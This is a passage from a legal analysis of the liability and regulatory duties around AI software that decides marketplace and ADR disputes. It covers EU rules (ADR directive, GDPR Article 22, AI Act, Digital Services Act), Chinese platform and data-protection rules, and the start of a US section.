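### Claims against the platform

A buyer who wrongly loses should first consider a claim against the seller, who has the money. A marketplace's verdict does not normally prevent a court from deciding the sale dispute afresh, and the buyer would not have to prove anything about the software. However, the seller may be abroad or hard to identify, and the court fee may exceed the price of the item.

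The platform is easier to find and has more money. It would struggle to avoid liability by blaming its software, as Air Canada tried to do in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small claims, rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received CAD 650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

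The decision does not bind other courts, and it applies only partly to wrong verdicts. Moffatt had relied on false information when buying a ticket. A buyer who loses a dispute usually hasn't acted on the verdict, so a claim would have to rest on the platform's terms, for example a promise to apply its published rules or to run the process with reasonable care. The closest parallel is a buyer who misses the deadline to sue the seller because they relied on the software's incorrect statement that they had no legal claim.

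Platform terms often limit liability, exclude indirect losses and require disputes to go to arbitration. Courts in the EU and the UK can refuse to apply unfair terms to consumers, but a seller who trades as a business has less protection. For example, a seller who lost an account after three wrong verdicts would have to show that the terms don't bar the claim, show that the verdicts were wrong, prove that they caused the closure and estimate the lost sales.

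### Claims against arbitrators and the bodies that appoint them

Arbitrators have strong protection against claims by losing parties. In England, they are liable for what they do as arbitrators only if they act in bad faith. US courts grant them broad immunity and extend it to the organisations that administer arbitrations. Quebec protects them unless they act in bad faith or commit an intentional or gross fault. The usual justification is that someone who fears a lawsuit from the loser cannot decide freely, and that the loser can ask a court to annul the award instead.

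That justification is weaker when the complaint is about unchecked software. Failing to look up five references might count as gross fault, but the Quebec court did not have to decide this because Osman asked only for annulment. A consumer might spend thousands on a successful challenge and get only a second arbitration.

The liability of an arbitration body that supplies the software is less clear. English law protects such bodies when they appoint arbitrators, and they are not liable for an arbitrator's mistakes merely because they made the appointment. Drafting the award with their own system goes well beyond appointing an arbitrator. US immunity is broad enough that it might cover this work too, although a court could treat the software as a commercial product used in arbitration.

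A marketplace would have difficulty claiming an arbitrator's immunity. The parties did not jointly select it as an arbitrator, it earns fees from the transactions it judges, and its users lack the annulment procedure that justifies protecting arbitrators. ADR entities and ombudsman schemes fall in between, and their liability depends on the statute or contract they work under. Administrative Law Matters, a blog on public law, describes the Quebec ruling as a warning to anyone who adjudicates, but that does not mean every adjudicator would have to pay damages.

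### Claims against the developer

The buyer and seller normally have no contract with the company that built the system. They could sue it for negligence, but many legal systems are reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, without injury or property damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not solve this problem.

The directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

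But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for such purposes. Its preamble states that purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. A buyer who wrongly loses a $60 refund therefore has no claim under the directive, however defective the software was. A company that sells on the marketplace has no claim either, because only natural persons can receive compensation.

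The directive could apply in a few unusual situations. If a fault in the dispute software destroyed a buyer's family photographs, the buyer might recover the cost of restoring them. If the vacuum cleaner caught fire after the software refused a refund, the directive would cover the damage to the kitchen, but the natural defendant would be the vacuum cleaner's manufacturer. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion may cover a research release such as *CyberJurors*, but a company that built it into a commercial product could still be liable for that product.

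In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have fitted financial claims better. It would have covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law recognised. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants have to rely on national rules of evidence and negligence. The proposal would have given marketplace users only limited help, because it would not have created a new right to compensation and its disclosure rules would have applied only if the dispute software counted as high-risk.

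### The records a claimant would need

Osman could prove its case by searching legal databases because the award contained false citations. LaPaglia's only evidence was the style of a paragraph and a few odd statements. A buyer who loses a dispute on a marketplace may have even less evidence, since a short refusal contains no citations to check.

A losing party who challenges the human review would need the log of the automated decision and a record of who reviewed the case, when they opened it, which files they viewed, whether they had already seen the software's answer and what they changed. A log showing that an employee confirmed a verdict after 20 seconds without opening the buyer's two-minute video would be far better evidence than a chatbot's guess about the wording. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection.

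The operator has to keep these records until after the deadline for bringing a claim. In Quebec, people have up to three years to sue for breach of contract. If the operator deletes the videos when its 14-day appeal period ends, only the parties can show what the reviewer watched, and only if they still have copies. The operator could delete most files on schedule but keep those from any case in which a party has complained.

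A log doesn't prove that a verdict was wrong. The buyer would still need evidence that the vacuum cleaner did not charge, and a seller would need evidence that an account closure caused lost sales. Few people will gather all this for a small sum. The 1,546 wrongly rejected buyers in the earlier example would have lost about $93,000 in total, at an average of $60 each, but none would have enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

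The operator can correct such losses without waiting for claims. Suppose an appeal shows that the software ignored prompt complaints, as it did in the invented vacuum cleaner verdict. The operator could search its records for other buyers who complained promptly and lost, rerun their cases with the mistake fixed, and send any with a different winner to a person for review. It would then repay the buyers who should have won, including those who never appealed.

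## What European Union law requires

An operator that checks for its own mistakes and repays people who never appealed does more than EU law requires. What the law requires depends on who decides the dispute. A listed ADR entity will soon have to offer a human review of any outcome that software helped to produce. A marketplace that settles sales between private users may have few duties to them beyond ordinary data protection.

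### The right to a human review in consumer ADR

*Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) amends the 2013 directive that sets quality rules for ADR entities. Under the new Article 5(2)(d), an ADR entity that uses "automated means" in its decision-making must tell the parties in advance that it does so, in a clear and easily accessible way. Either party can then ask for a natural person from the entity to review the outcome, and point (e) requires the entity to tell them about this right. The reviewer must meet the usual standards of expertise, independence and impartiality.

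The rule applies to disputes of any value, including one over a €30 vacuum cleaner. It also covers software that only helps a person decide, so an entity cannot avoid it by having an employee sign the verdict. "Automated means" is broader than AI and would include a simple script that rejects every complaint filed after a fixed date.

Recital 21, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the directive, defines decision-making as anything that influences the outcome or the choice of whether to take the case, except purely administrative or technical tasks. Software that turns complaints away is therefore covered. However, the right to a review applies to "the outcome of the ADR procedure", and an entity could argue that a complaint it refused to take never had an outcome. Member states could close this gap when they write the directive into national law.

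The directive mostly leaves the quality of the review to the entity. It sets no deadline, does not require the reviewer to examine the original evidence, and does not exclude the employee who signed the first decision. A reviewer who read the software's answer first and quickly agreed with it could satisfy the wording. The review also happens only on request, so if few losing parties ask for one, most errors will go uncorrected.

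Recital 21 calls for the use of automated means to be "fully transparent", but the binding article requires only notice that the entity uses them. The article does not mention error rates or how the software works. The 2013 directive already entitles the parties to a written statement of the grounds for the outcome, so a losing buyer can at least check those grounds.

### When the trader pays the adjudicator

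Some adjudicators, such as an in-house ombudsman at a large retailer, are employed or paid exclusively by one trader. Member states can accept them as consumer ADR under extra conditions. The new directive adds the condition that the ADR entity may access only data that is strictly related to the case and that the trader or consumer has specifically provided.

This would stop a retailer from connecting the ombudsman's software to its whole customer database. The eBay program described earlier relied heavily on account histories, so a similar program would lose much of its information. The retailer could still submit a buyer's earlier claims if they were strictly related to the dispute, but the buyer could then see and answer them.

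These trader-paid schemes must also publish the share of outcomes that favour consumers and the share that favour traders. This is the closest the ADR rules come to requiring statistics for each side. The figures would not show whether the right side won.

### When the review right starts, and who can use it

The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes*. Member states must adopt the necessary national rules by 20 March 2028 and apply them from 20 September 2028. ADR entities have no new duties to the parties until those rules apply.

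Many buyers will still find no ADR entity that can help them. Where participation is voluntary, a trader has up to 20 working days to reply to an invitation, or 30 in complex cases. If the trader does not reply, the entity may treat this as a refusal and close the case. The directive opens ADR to traders outside the EU, who account for at least two in five online purchases by EU consumers, but only if the trader and the consumer both request it.

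### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to both marketplaces and ADR entities. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It protects only natural persons, so a sole trader can rely on it but a company cannot.

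An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A marketplace that falls under Article 22 will therefore almost always have to offer a human appeal.

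The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

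This makes it risky for a marketplace to rely on a token human check. The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines already required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, but the same problem arises when a marketplace's own employees almost always follow the software. *CyberJurors* disagreed with human juries in 27% of cases. If employees reviewing its verdicts changed only 1% of them, the operator would struggle to show that people were making the decisions.

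In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit company had actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula or a list of every computing step would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

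The changed-fact explanations discussed earlier fit this judgment well. For example, the buyer could be told that a video of the battery after an hour on the charger would probably have reversed the verdict. This is much closer to what the Court described than a list of arguments. The written summary in *CyberJurors* would probably not be enough, because it does not explain why the winner won.

### Is a €30 refund significant enough?

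The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether Article 22 covers the loss of a small refund. The GDPR's examples, recruitment without human involvement and the automatic refusal of online credit, are more serious. Under the 2018 guidelines, qualifying effects include a prolonged impact or a significant change in someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices. Losing €30 once has no such effect on most people.

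The Court in the Austrian case did not have to decide how serious it was to refuse the customer a €10-a-month phone contract, so the case does not establish that a decision about a small sum has a serious effect. The customer also lost access to a contract, which can matter much more than its monthly price.

A buyer has a better argument under the other half of the test, legal effects. Under the guidelines, these include effects on a person's rights under a contract. In 2021 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing company Ola, whose software deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement. The court reasoned that such a penalty affected the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. A verdict that moves a buyer's payment under a marketplace's terms seems to affect the buyer's rights in a similar way.

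The buyer keeps every legal right against the seller and can still go to court, as the operator can point out, but this does not help much when the court fee exceeds €30. An operator who makes this argument also overlooks the buyer's separate contract with the marketplace, which may promise a refund if the goods do not match the description.

A single €30 loss is probably not "similarly significant" for an ordinary buyer, but the contract argument is strong enough that an operator would be unwise to ignore Article 22. The case for applying it is much stronger if losing disputes can lead to account closure, particularly for a seller who relies on the sales for income.

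The test also applies to one person at a time, so it works poorly for small automated decisions. Software can cause a large total loss across many buyers even if no individual loss is large enough to count.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the article's current prohibition with limited exceptions.

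Member states also had reservations. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, presents a compromise text that keeps the prohibition but would make the contract exception easier to use. An automated decision could be "necessary" even if a person could have made it. At present, a buyer can argue that software is not necessary on a marketplace where human juries already decide disputes. The compromise would defeat that argument but keep the right to human intervention.

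The EU has not adopted any of these changes, and a coalition was still appealing to legislators over the package on 19 November 2026, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

### When dispute software is high-risk

The AI Act regulates AI systems regardless of how much the dispute is worth. Point 8(a) of Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It extends this classification to systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61 limits the extension to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

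The European Commission explains how it interprets these words in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. ADR includes arbitration, mediation, conciliation, ombudsmen and complaints boards. Whether an outcome has legal effects depends on national law. An arbitral award normally does, but a recommendation that both parties can ignore does not. The outcome need only be able to bind one side, as in schemes whose decisions bind only the trader.

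The same software, making the same mistakes, would therefore be high-risk in a scheme that binds the trader but not in one that only recommends. This is odd, because a consumer who trusts the scheme may give up after a wrong recommendation just as readily as after a binding refusal. The distinction is at least clear, since an ADR entity can tell from its own rules whether a procedure binds the trader.

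Under the draft, a provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed) cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to approve its output. The AAA's AI Arbitrator would clearly be high-risk if it fell within the Act's territorial scope, because one of the Commission's examples is software that drafts decisions in small claims. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. The steps of *CyberJurors*, from reading the chat to counting the votes, would be assessed as one system.

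Exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, and some tools that detect patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people does not qualify for any of them. The draft's examples come from courts, but the Commission applies them to ADR too.

| What the software does | Is it high-risk if the outcome can bind a party? |
|---|---|
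| Sorts complaints by type | No, because this is a procedural or preparatory task |
| Recommends whether to accept a complaint | Yes, unless it makes only technical checks |
| Masks names and addresses | No |
| Arranges the evidence in a timeline | No, provided it does not evaluate the evidence |
| Compares the facts with past cases and suggests how precedents apply | Yes |
| Drafts a decision | Yes |

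Tools that write summaries are harder to classify. Under the draft, software that transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but that could change if AI then selects the key arguments. On that basis, a tool that summarises the chat about the vacuum cleaner could be high-risk if the decision-maker relied on the summary.

The draft's wording also needs work. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act joins researching and applying the law with "and", while the Commission reads this as "or", which covers many more tools. The draft's paragraphs on ADR use both words. The article also criticises the Commission for counting arbitration institutions as ADR bodies, because the arbitrators normally decide and the institution only administers. That objection is a good one for an institution that handles files and invoices, but weaker for the American Arbitration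 Association (AAA), which supplies the software that drafts the award.

The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the European Commission still presents the guidelines as a draft on its website. Even a final version would be the Commission's interpretation, which courts could reject.

### What the provider and the user would owe

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check its data for bias, and write technical documentation. The system must record events automatically and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must give the accuracy figures to the organisations that use it. The provider must also register the system and carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market.

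If applied to *CyberJurors*, these duties would cover several problems that Sun and colleagues leave open. A proper bias check should reveal that the system errs more often against buyers. Its provider would have to address or justify that difference, and could not report only one overall rate.

The Act also requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, watch for automation bias and decide not to use its output. This is more demanding than the ADR directive, which does not specify how the reviewer should work.

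An ADR entity or arbitrator that uses the system is a "deployer". It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, keep the logs for at least six months and tell the parties that it uses a high-risk system. If a decision based on the system has legal or similarly significant effects, a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

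The rules have two weak points. Providers of dispute software assess their own conformity, without review by an outside body. Six months of logs may also not be enough, because a party may have years to bring a claim.

### The deferral to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

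For systems listed in Annex III, including dispute software, the new date is 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the planned standards, on quality management. Providers that follow a published standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers, so this presumption is not yet available for most duties.

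An ADR entity will therefore have to meet the AI Act's duties almost ten months before the new right to a human review takes effect. The Act generally exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An entity that launched a system in 2027 could benefit from this exemption, but would have to consider whether each model update was a significant change. In the Kleros test, an update changed the winner in one of nine cases.

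The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT points out. They require chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that collects a buyer's complaint therefore has to be recognisable as a machine, but the rules are of little use for verdicts, because software that decides the case in the background does not interact with the buyer directly.

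### Account bans and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a human check that might seem to cover marketplace disputes. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a platform's decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decision does not bind the platform.

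These rights apply to moderation, meaning decisions against content or accounts because something is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. They do not apply when a platform refuses a refund. Small platforms are mostly exempt.

Suppose the seller of the vacuum cleaner loses the dispute, and the operator then suspends the seller's account for a misleading listing. Under the Act, the seller can demand human supervision of a complaint about the suspension, but not of a complaint about the refund that led to it. In practice the two overlap, because a reviewer can hardly decide whether the listing was misleading without asking whether the vacuum cleaner worked. These articles give no rights to a buyer who has lost only a payment.

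A 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses gives business sellers, but not private sellers, further complaint rights. The Commission has proposed repealing the regulation, while the Council's April compromise would keep parts of it.

### One vacuum cleaner in three forums

Suppose that a buyer in the EU pays €30 for the used vacuum cleaner, and that software like *CyberJurors* refuses the refund.

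If the seller is a second-hand dealer, the buyer may be able to use an ADR entity. In this example, the dealer has agreed to take part and is bound by the scheme's decisions. The buyer can already expect written grounds for the decision. From December 2027 the software would be classed as high-risk, even though the dealer won and has nothing to pay, because the classification depends on what the procedure can do. From September 2028 the buyer could ask for a human review. The buyer could normally still go to court.

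A contract might require arbitration even for a €30 dispute, although it would be an expensive way to settle one. The software is high-risk here too, because an award binds both sides. The ADR directive applies only if a member state has listed the arbitration body as an ADR entity. Article 22 does not apply if an arbitrator studies the file and decides, because the award is then not based solely on automated processing. It probably does apply if the arbitrator merely signs the draft, since an award clearly has legal effects. EU law on unfair terms may also protect a consumer who never negotiated the arbitration clause.

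*CyberJurors* models the remaining forum, a platform dispute process for sales between private users. The ADR directive does not apply, since neither user is a trader and the platform is not a listed entity. The AI Act's high-risk duties probably do not apply either. The Commission's draft describes ADR as adjudication with the help of an impartial body, and a marketplace that earns fees from the sale is not clearly such a body. The draft does not cover platforms' own refund procedures, so the final version could change this conclusion.

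| Duty | ADR entity, seller is a business | Binding arbitration | Platform process, private sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the parties that software is used | From September 2028; if high-risk, from December 2027 | From December 2027 | Only if Article 22 applies |
| Offer a human review | From September 2028 | Only if the award is solely automated | Only if Article 22 applies |
| Give reasons | Yes | Usually, under national arbitration law | Only if Article 22 applies |
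| Meet the AI Act's high-risk duties | From December 2027, if the outcome can bind a party | From December 2027 | Probably not |
| Allow complaints under the Digital Services Act | No | No | Only over listings or accounts |
| Follow the general rules on personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the duties designed for dispute resolution do not apply to the platform process. In the table, only the general data protection rules apply unconditionally to its refund verdicts. Yet the process offers the parties less independence than an ADR entity does, and it can move their money faster.

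An operator could lose some of this advantage by hiring an outside company to decide the cases. The company might be impartial enough to count as an ADR body, and its decisions might have legal effects under the platform's terms. The operator would then face heavier duties because it had improved the procedure, which is a poor incentive.

The buyer can also use the ADR system indirectly. The marketplace is itself a trader that supplies a digital service to its users, and the amended directive covers such services even if consumers provide personal data instead of paying money. A buyer could therefore take a complaint about the marketplace to an ADR entity, for example that it broke its promise to apply its published rules. The complaint would concern the marketplace's conduct, not the seller's, and the marketplace could usually decline to take part.

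### How the law compares with the developers' safeguards

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the intended purpose and deployers to follow the instructions. A company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An arbitration body that downloaded *CyberJurors* and used it for binding awards would therefore take on those duties, whatever limits Sun and colleagues had recommended.

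A marketplace outside the high-risk category has more freedom and is limited mainly by the GDPR's rule that an organisation may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The Digital Omnibus could weaken this rule for research. EDRi warns that the Commission's broader definition of research could let companies treat commercial AI development as research. The Council of the EU's compromise would require research to be independent, contribute to the public interest and produce verifiable results. A marketplace training a model on old dispute files to save staff costs would struggle to meet that definition.

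Existing law is more precise on access control than the developers' proposal. Article 25 of the GDPR prohibits default settings that open personal data to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Showing a file to 17 assigned jurors may comply, but putting identifiable case files on a public download page is much harder to defend. Article 25 currently binds the organisation that controls the data (the controller). The Council's compromise would extend it to companies that process data on the controller's behalf, such as a supplier running the model.

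EU law requires an operator to use no more personal data than it needs, but not to anonymise dispute files. The developers' claim to have eliminated the privacy risk goes further than this requirement, but failure to comply with the law has consequences. The law is also stricter about health data. If Article 22 applies, an operator deciding a dispute over a hearing aid may need the buyer's explicit consent before software can base the verdict on such data. The compromise would add an exception for sensitive data that an AI system processes only incidentally. This might cover a medicine bottle in the background of a video, but not the hearing aid in dispute.

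The law requires less disclosure than a losing party needs. Depending on the forum, the parties may learn that software was involved and receive reasons for the decision. None of the four laws entitles them to the system's error rates for buyers and for sellers. The provider of a high-risk system must disclose the system's accuracy to the ADR entity that uses it, but the entity does not have to share the figures with the parties.

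The main requirement the law adds to what Sun and colleagues propose is human review. In a private sale on a marketplace, the right to human review depends on whether Article 22 covers a €30 refund, which is unsettled. An operator can deal with most of that uncertainty by offering everyone a human appeal. It would still need to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22, but it would already have the most important safeguard they require.

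## What the law requires in China, the United States and the United Kingdom

In China, a user who appeals against a measure taken under a platform's rules can demand that a person decide the appeal if only software is handling it, however small the sum. Many EU marketplaces can still avoid this duty, and the United States and the United Kingdom have no equivalent rule for platforms. However, US law gives some buyers a way around a platform's verdict through their credit card issuer.

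### Chinese rules for a platform's own process

China's E-Commerce Law lets a platform operator run its own dispute mechanism. Under Article 63, the operator must publish the rules, decide fairly and respect the principle of voluntariness. *Electronic Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2018), the official English text, also lists mediation, complaints to the authorities, arbitration and court action as ways to settle a dispute.

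Article 62 helps a losing party who sues, because it requires the operator to produce the original contract and transaction records. The operator is liable if it loses, alters or withholds them and the court cannot establish the facts as a result. An operator might still refuse to hand over the votes of 17 simulated jurors, because they are arguably neither a contract nor a transaction record.

More detailed rules took effect on 1 February 2026, in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), or Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Online Trading Platform Rules. The regulator issued them jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the internet and personal data. The Measures expressly cover a platform's rules for handling disputes. Operators must publish their rules, highlight the parts on disputes and explain them on request. Before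 changing the rules, operators must invite comments and give at least seven days' notice. They must also keep three years of old versions available.

If the eight judgment rules in *CyberJurors* count as platform rules, a Chinese operator could not keep them secret or change them with immediate effect. The operator could argue that the rules are only internal instructions in a prompt. Changing the model can change who wins a dispute, but it would probably not count as changing the rules.

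Article 19 of the Measures applies when an operator takes action under its rules that harms a business or consumer on the platform. The operator must explain the facts, reasons and basis for the action, offer a convenient way to appeal, and review any appeal promptly. If it reviews the appeal using only AI or similar technology, the appellant can ask for a human decision and the operator must provide one. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule also protects companies and applies however serious the effect is.

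The operator has to explain which law or rule the user broke, a requirement that fits some verdicts better than others. It works for a seller who must repay a buyer because of a misleading listing. But a buyer who failed to prove a fault has broken no rule, and the operator could argue that refusing a refund is not a "measure". Private sales raise another doubt, because someone who sells one old vacuum cleaner may be neither a business nor a consumer. This could affect many sellers on the second-hand platform that VerdictBench comes from.

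The Measures also do not specify who the human decision-maker should be or what evidence they should examine. A panel of user jurors would probably qualify, in which case the appeal would return to the procedure that the software had replaced. The Measures do not expressly require the operator to disclose that software made a decision, and a losing party who does not know this may never think to ask for a human decision-maker.

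Other articles require operators to allocate the burden of proof fairly and, if they lighten it for one side, to guard against abuse. Operators are responsible for mistakes by outside organisations and people they engage to apply the rules, so an operator could not simply blame a company that ran its simulated jury. They also may not restrict a consumer's right to complain, go to arbitration or sue, so a consumer who loses on the platform can still pursue the dispute elsewhere.

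An operator that unreasonably restricts appeals risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) if no other law sets a penalty. But the Measures set no specific fine for breaching Article 19 or imposing an unfair burden of proof. Regulators can still summon the operator's managers and demand changes, which is serious for a large Chinese company but gives no money to a buyer who lost the dispute.

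In *The online business platform as rule maker and rule enforcer*, Peking University law professor Xue explains why the regulators acted. Xue finds that platforms already publish their rules but often don't tell businesses the factual basis for penalties, and don't adequately protect businesses' right to appeal. Competition for customers also leads platforms to sacrifice sellers' interests. Xue's main example is the refund-only rule.

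### Refund-only claims after the ban

Article 27 of the Measures prohibits operators from forcing businesses, directly or in disguise, to give refunds without getting the goods back. Sellers can still offer such refunds themselves.

One seller's experience suggests that practice has changed less than the rules. Legal Daily's *“仅退款”换马甲？* (1 December 2026) describes a durian seller named Cheng, whose customer complained of mould in late April, almost three months after the Measures took effect. The buyer's photograph showed one side of the fruit rotten and the other firm. The platform approved a refund of 190.71 yuan (about $27) at around 10:50 a.m. Cheng appealed with a video of the fruit being packed, and lost by about 11:30.

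Cheng then travelled to the buyer's province twice, hired a lawyer and searched rubbish bins until the packaging turned up. The buyer admitted to the police that the photograph was fake and received seven days' detention. The platform repaid Cheng, who had spent more than 5,000 yuan, only after that. The platform said it had accepted the photograph because its system showed a new account with no record of malicious refunds.

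A person may have reviewed the appeal despite the quick rejection, since the operator promises checks by both software and staff, and an employee can reject an appeal in under a minute. But Cheng says the platform later explained that it had previously had no channel for reconsidering the case. If so, the refusal is hard to reconcile with Article 19, which already entitled sellers to ask for a human decision.

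Several platforms have since renamed the procedure "refund first", according to Legal Daily. The buyer still gets the money at once, and the seller has to recover it. Cheng estimates that such claims make up 3–4% of monthly sales, about the same as before the ban. Chen Yinjiang, a consumer law specialist interviewed by the newspaper, considers refunding without strict checks and leaving the seller to prove the claim false to be disguised compulsion. Chen still supports quick refunds for honest buyers, and suggests that platforms decide how thoroughly to check a claim by the type and price of the goods. The article relies mainly on aggrieved sellers, so it is much better evidence of how appeals can fail than of how often they fail.

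In June 2026 Beijing's market regulator summoned five e-commerce platforms, including Taobao and Pinduoduo. It found that Pinduoduo's rules unilaterally released the company from liability in product disputes, in violation of its legal duties, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). In November the national regulator again reminded platforms to respect sellers' freedom to run their own businesses.

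In China, a platform that forces a seller into unreasonable terms, including refunds without returns, can currently be fined at most 2 million yuan (about $280,000) in serious cases. A proposed amendment to the E-Commerce Law, *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）* (NPC Observer, 2026), would raise this maximum to 5 million yuan and allow fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover in the worst cases. It would also make a platform and its contractor jointly liable for losses when the contractor performs certain of the platform's duties. Those duties are in a different part of the law from the article on dispute mechanisms, so joint liability might not cover a buyer harmed by outsourced verdict software.

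The draft leaves Article 63 unchanged. Comments closed on 4 August 2026, and the authorities had given no timetable for finalising the draft, according to *China's proposed amendments to its 2019 E-Commerce Law*, a page by New Zealand's foreign ministry.

### Chinese data protection law and the courts

Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires automated decision-making to be transparent and its results to be fair and impartial. If a decision may significantly affect a person's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means.

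The word "significant" creates the same uncertainty about small refunds as in the EU. A second obstacle is that Article 73 defines automated decision-making in terms of programs that analyse or assess a person's behaviour, interests, or economic, health or credit status. Software that assesses a buyer's fraud risk clearly does this, but an operator could argue that Article 24 does not apply to software that only decides whether a battery is faulty, because such software assesses an object. A buyer could answer that the jurors also judge whether each party acted honestly.

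A losing party in China therefore has two possible routes to a human decision. The 2026 Measures are easier to use when the operator has penalised a user, because the user does not have to prove a significant effect. Article 24 is more useful to a private seller, because it protects individuals whether or not they are consumers.

The data protection law also affects the jury procedure, because an organisation generally needs a person's separate consent before it makes their data public or gives it to another organisation that will decide how to use it. A buyer who accepts a marketplace's terms may not have given the consent needed to publish a case file that still identifies them, such as a file in a public benchmark whose de-identification failed.

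AI has a much narrower role in court. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allow AI to find similar cases, review evidence and help draft documents, but bar it from replacing the judge, however much the technology improves. Its output is only for reference, and the person who decides the case remains accountable. Users can choose whether to use these tools and can stop at any time.

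A simulated jury could therefore give a Chinese judge an opinion, but its vote could not decide the case. The Opinions bind courts but not marketplaces, where the same vote could decide who gets the money. A party who loses on a marketplace can still take the underlying dispute to court.

Suing the platform over its software is harder. In September 2026 the court issued further opinions on how judges should decide disputes about AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that claimants outside contract law must generally prove fault, unless another law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how transparent the system is, what risks it creates and whether the defendant could foresee and control them. The AI itself bears no responsibility. An operator that knew its software erred more often against buyers and did nothing would have a weak defence, but a buyer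 would still need to obtain the error rates.

*China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that the opinions also make businesses liable for harm from unreasonable differential treatment by algorithms. This could help buyers whose verdicts change when the operator's software is given a different region or name. An overall difference in error rates between buyers and sellers is less clearly unequal treatment, because the two sides must prove different things.

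### Arbitration clauses in the United States

The United States has no federal law on automated verdicts. Unless a state law or the contract provides otherwise, a marketplace can use software to refuse a refund without disclosing that the decision was automated, giving detailed reasons or offering an appeal to a person. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, for example if a platform advertises a human review that never happens. It does not normally reopen individual refund disputes.

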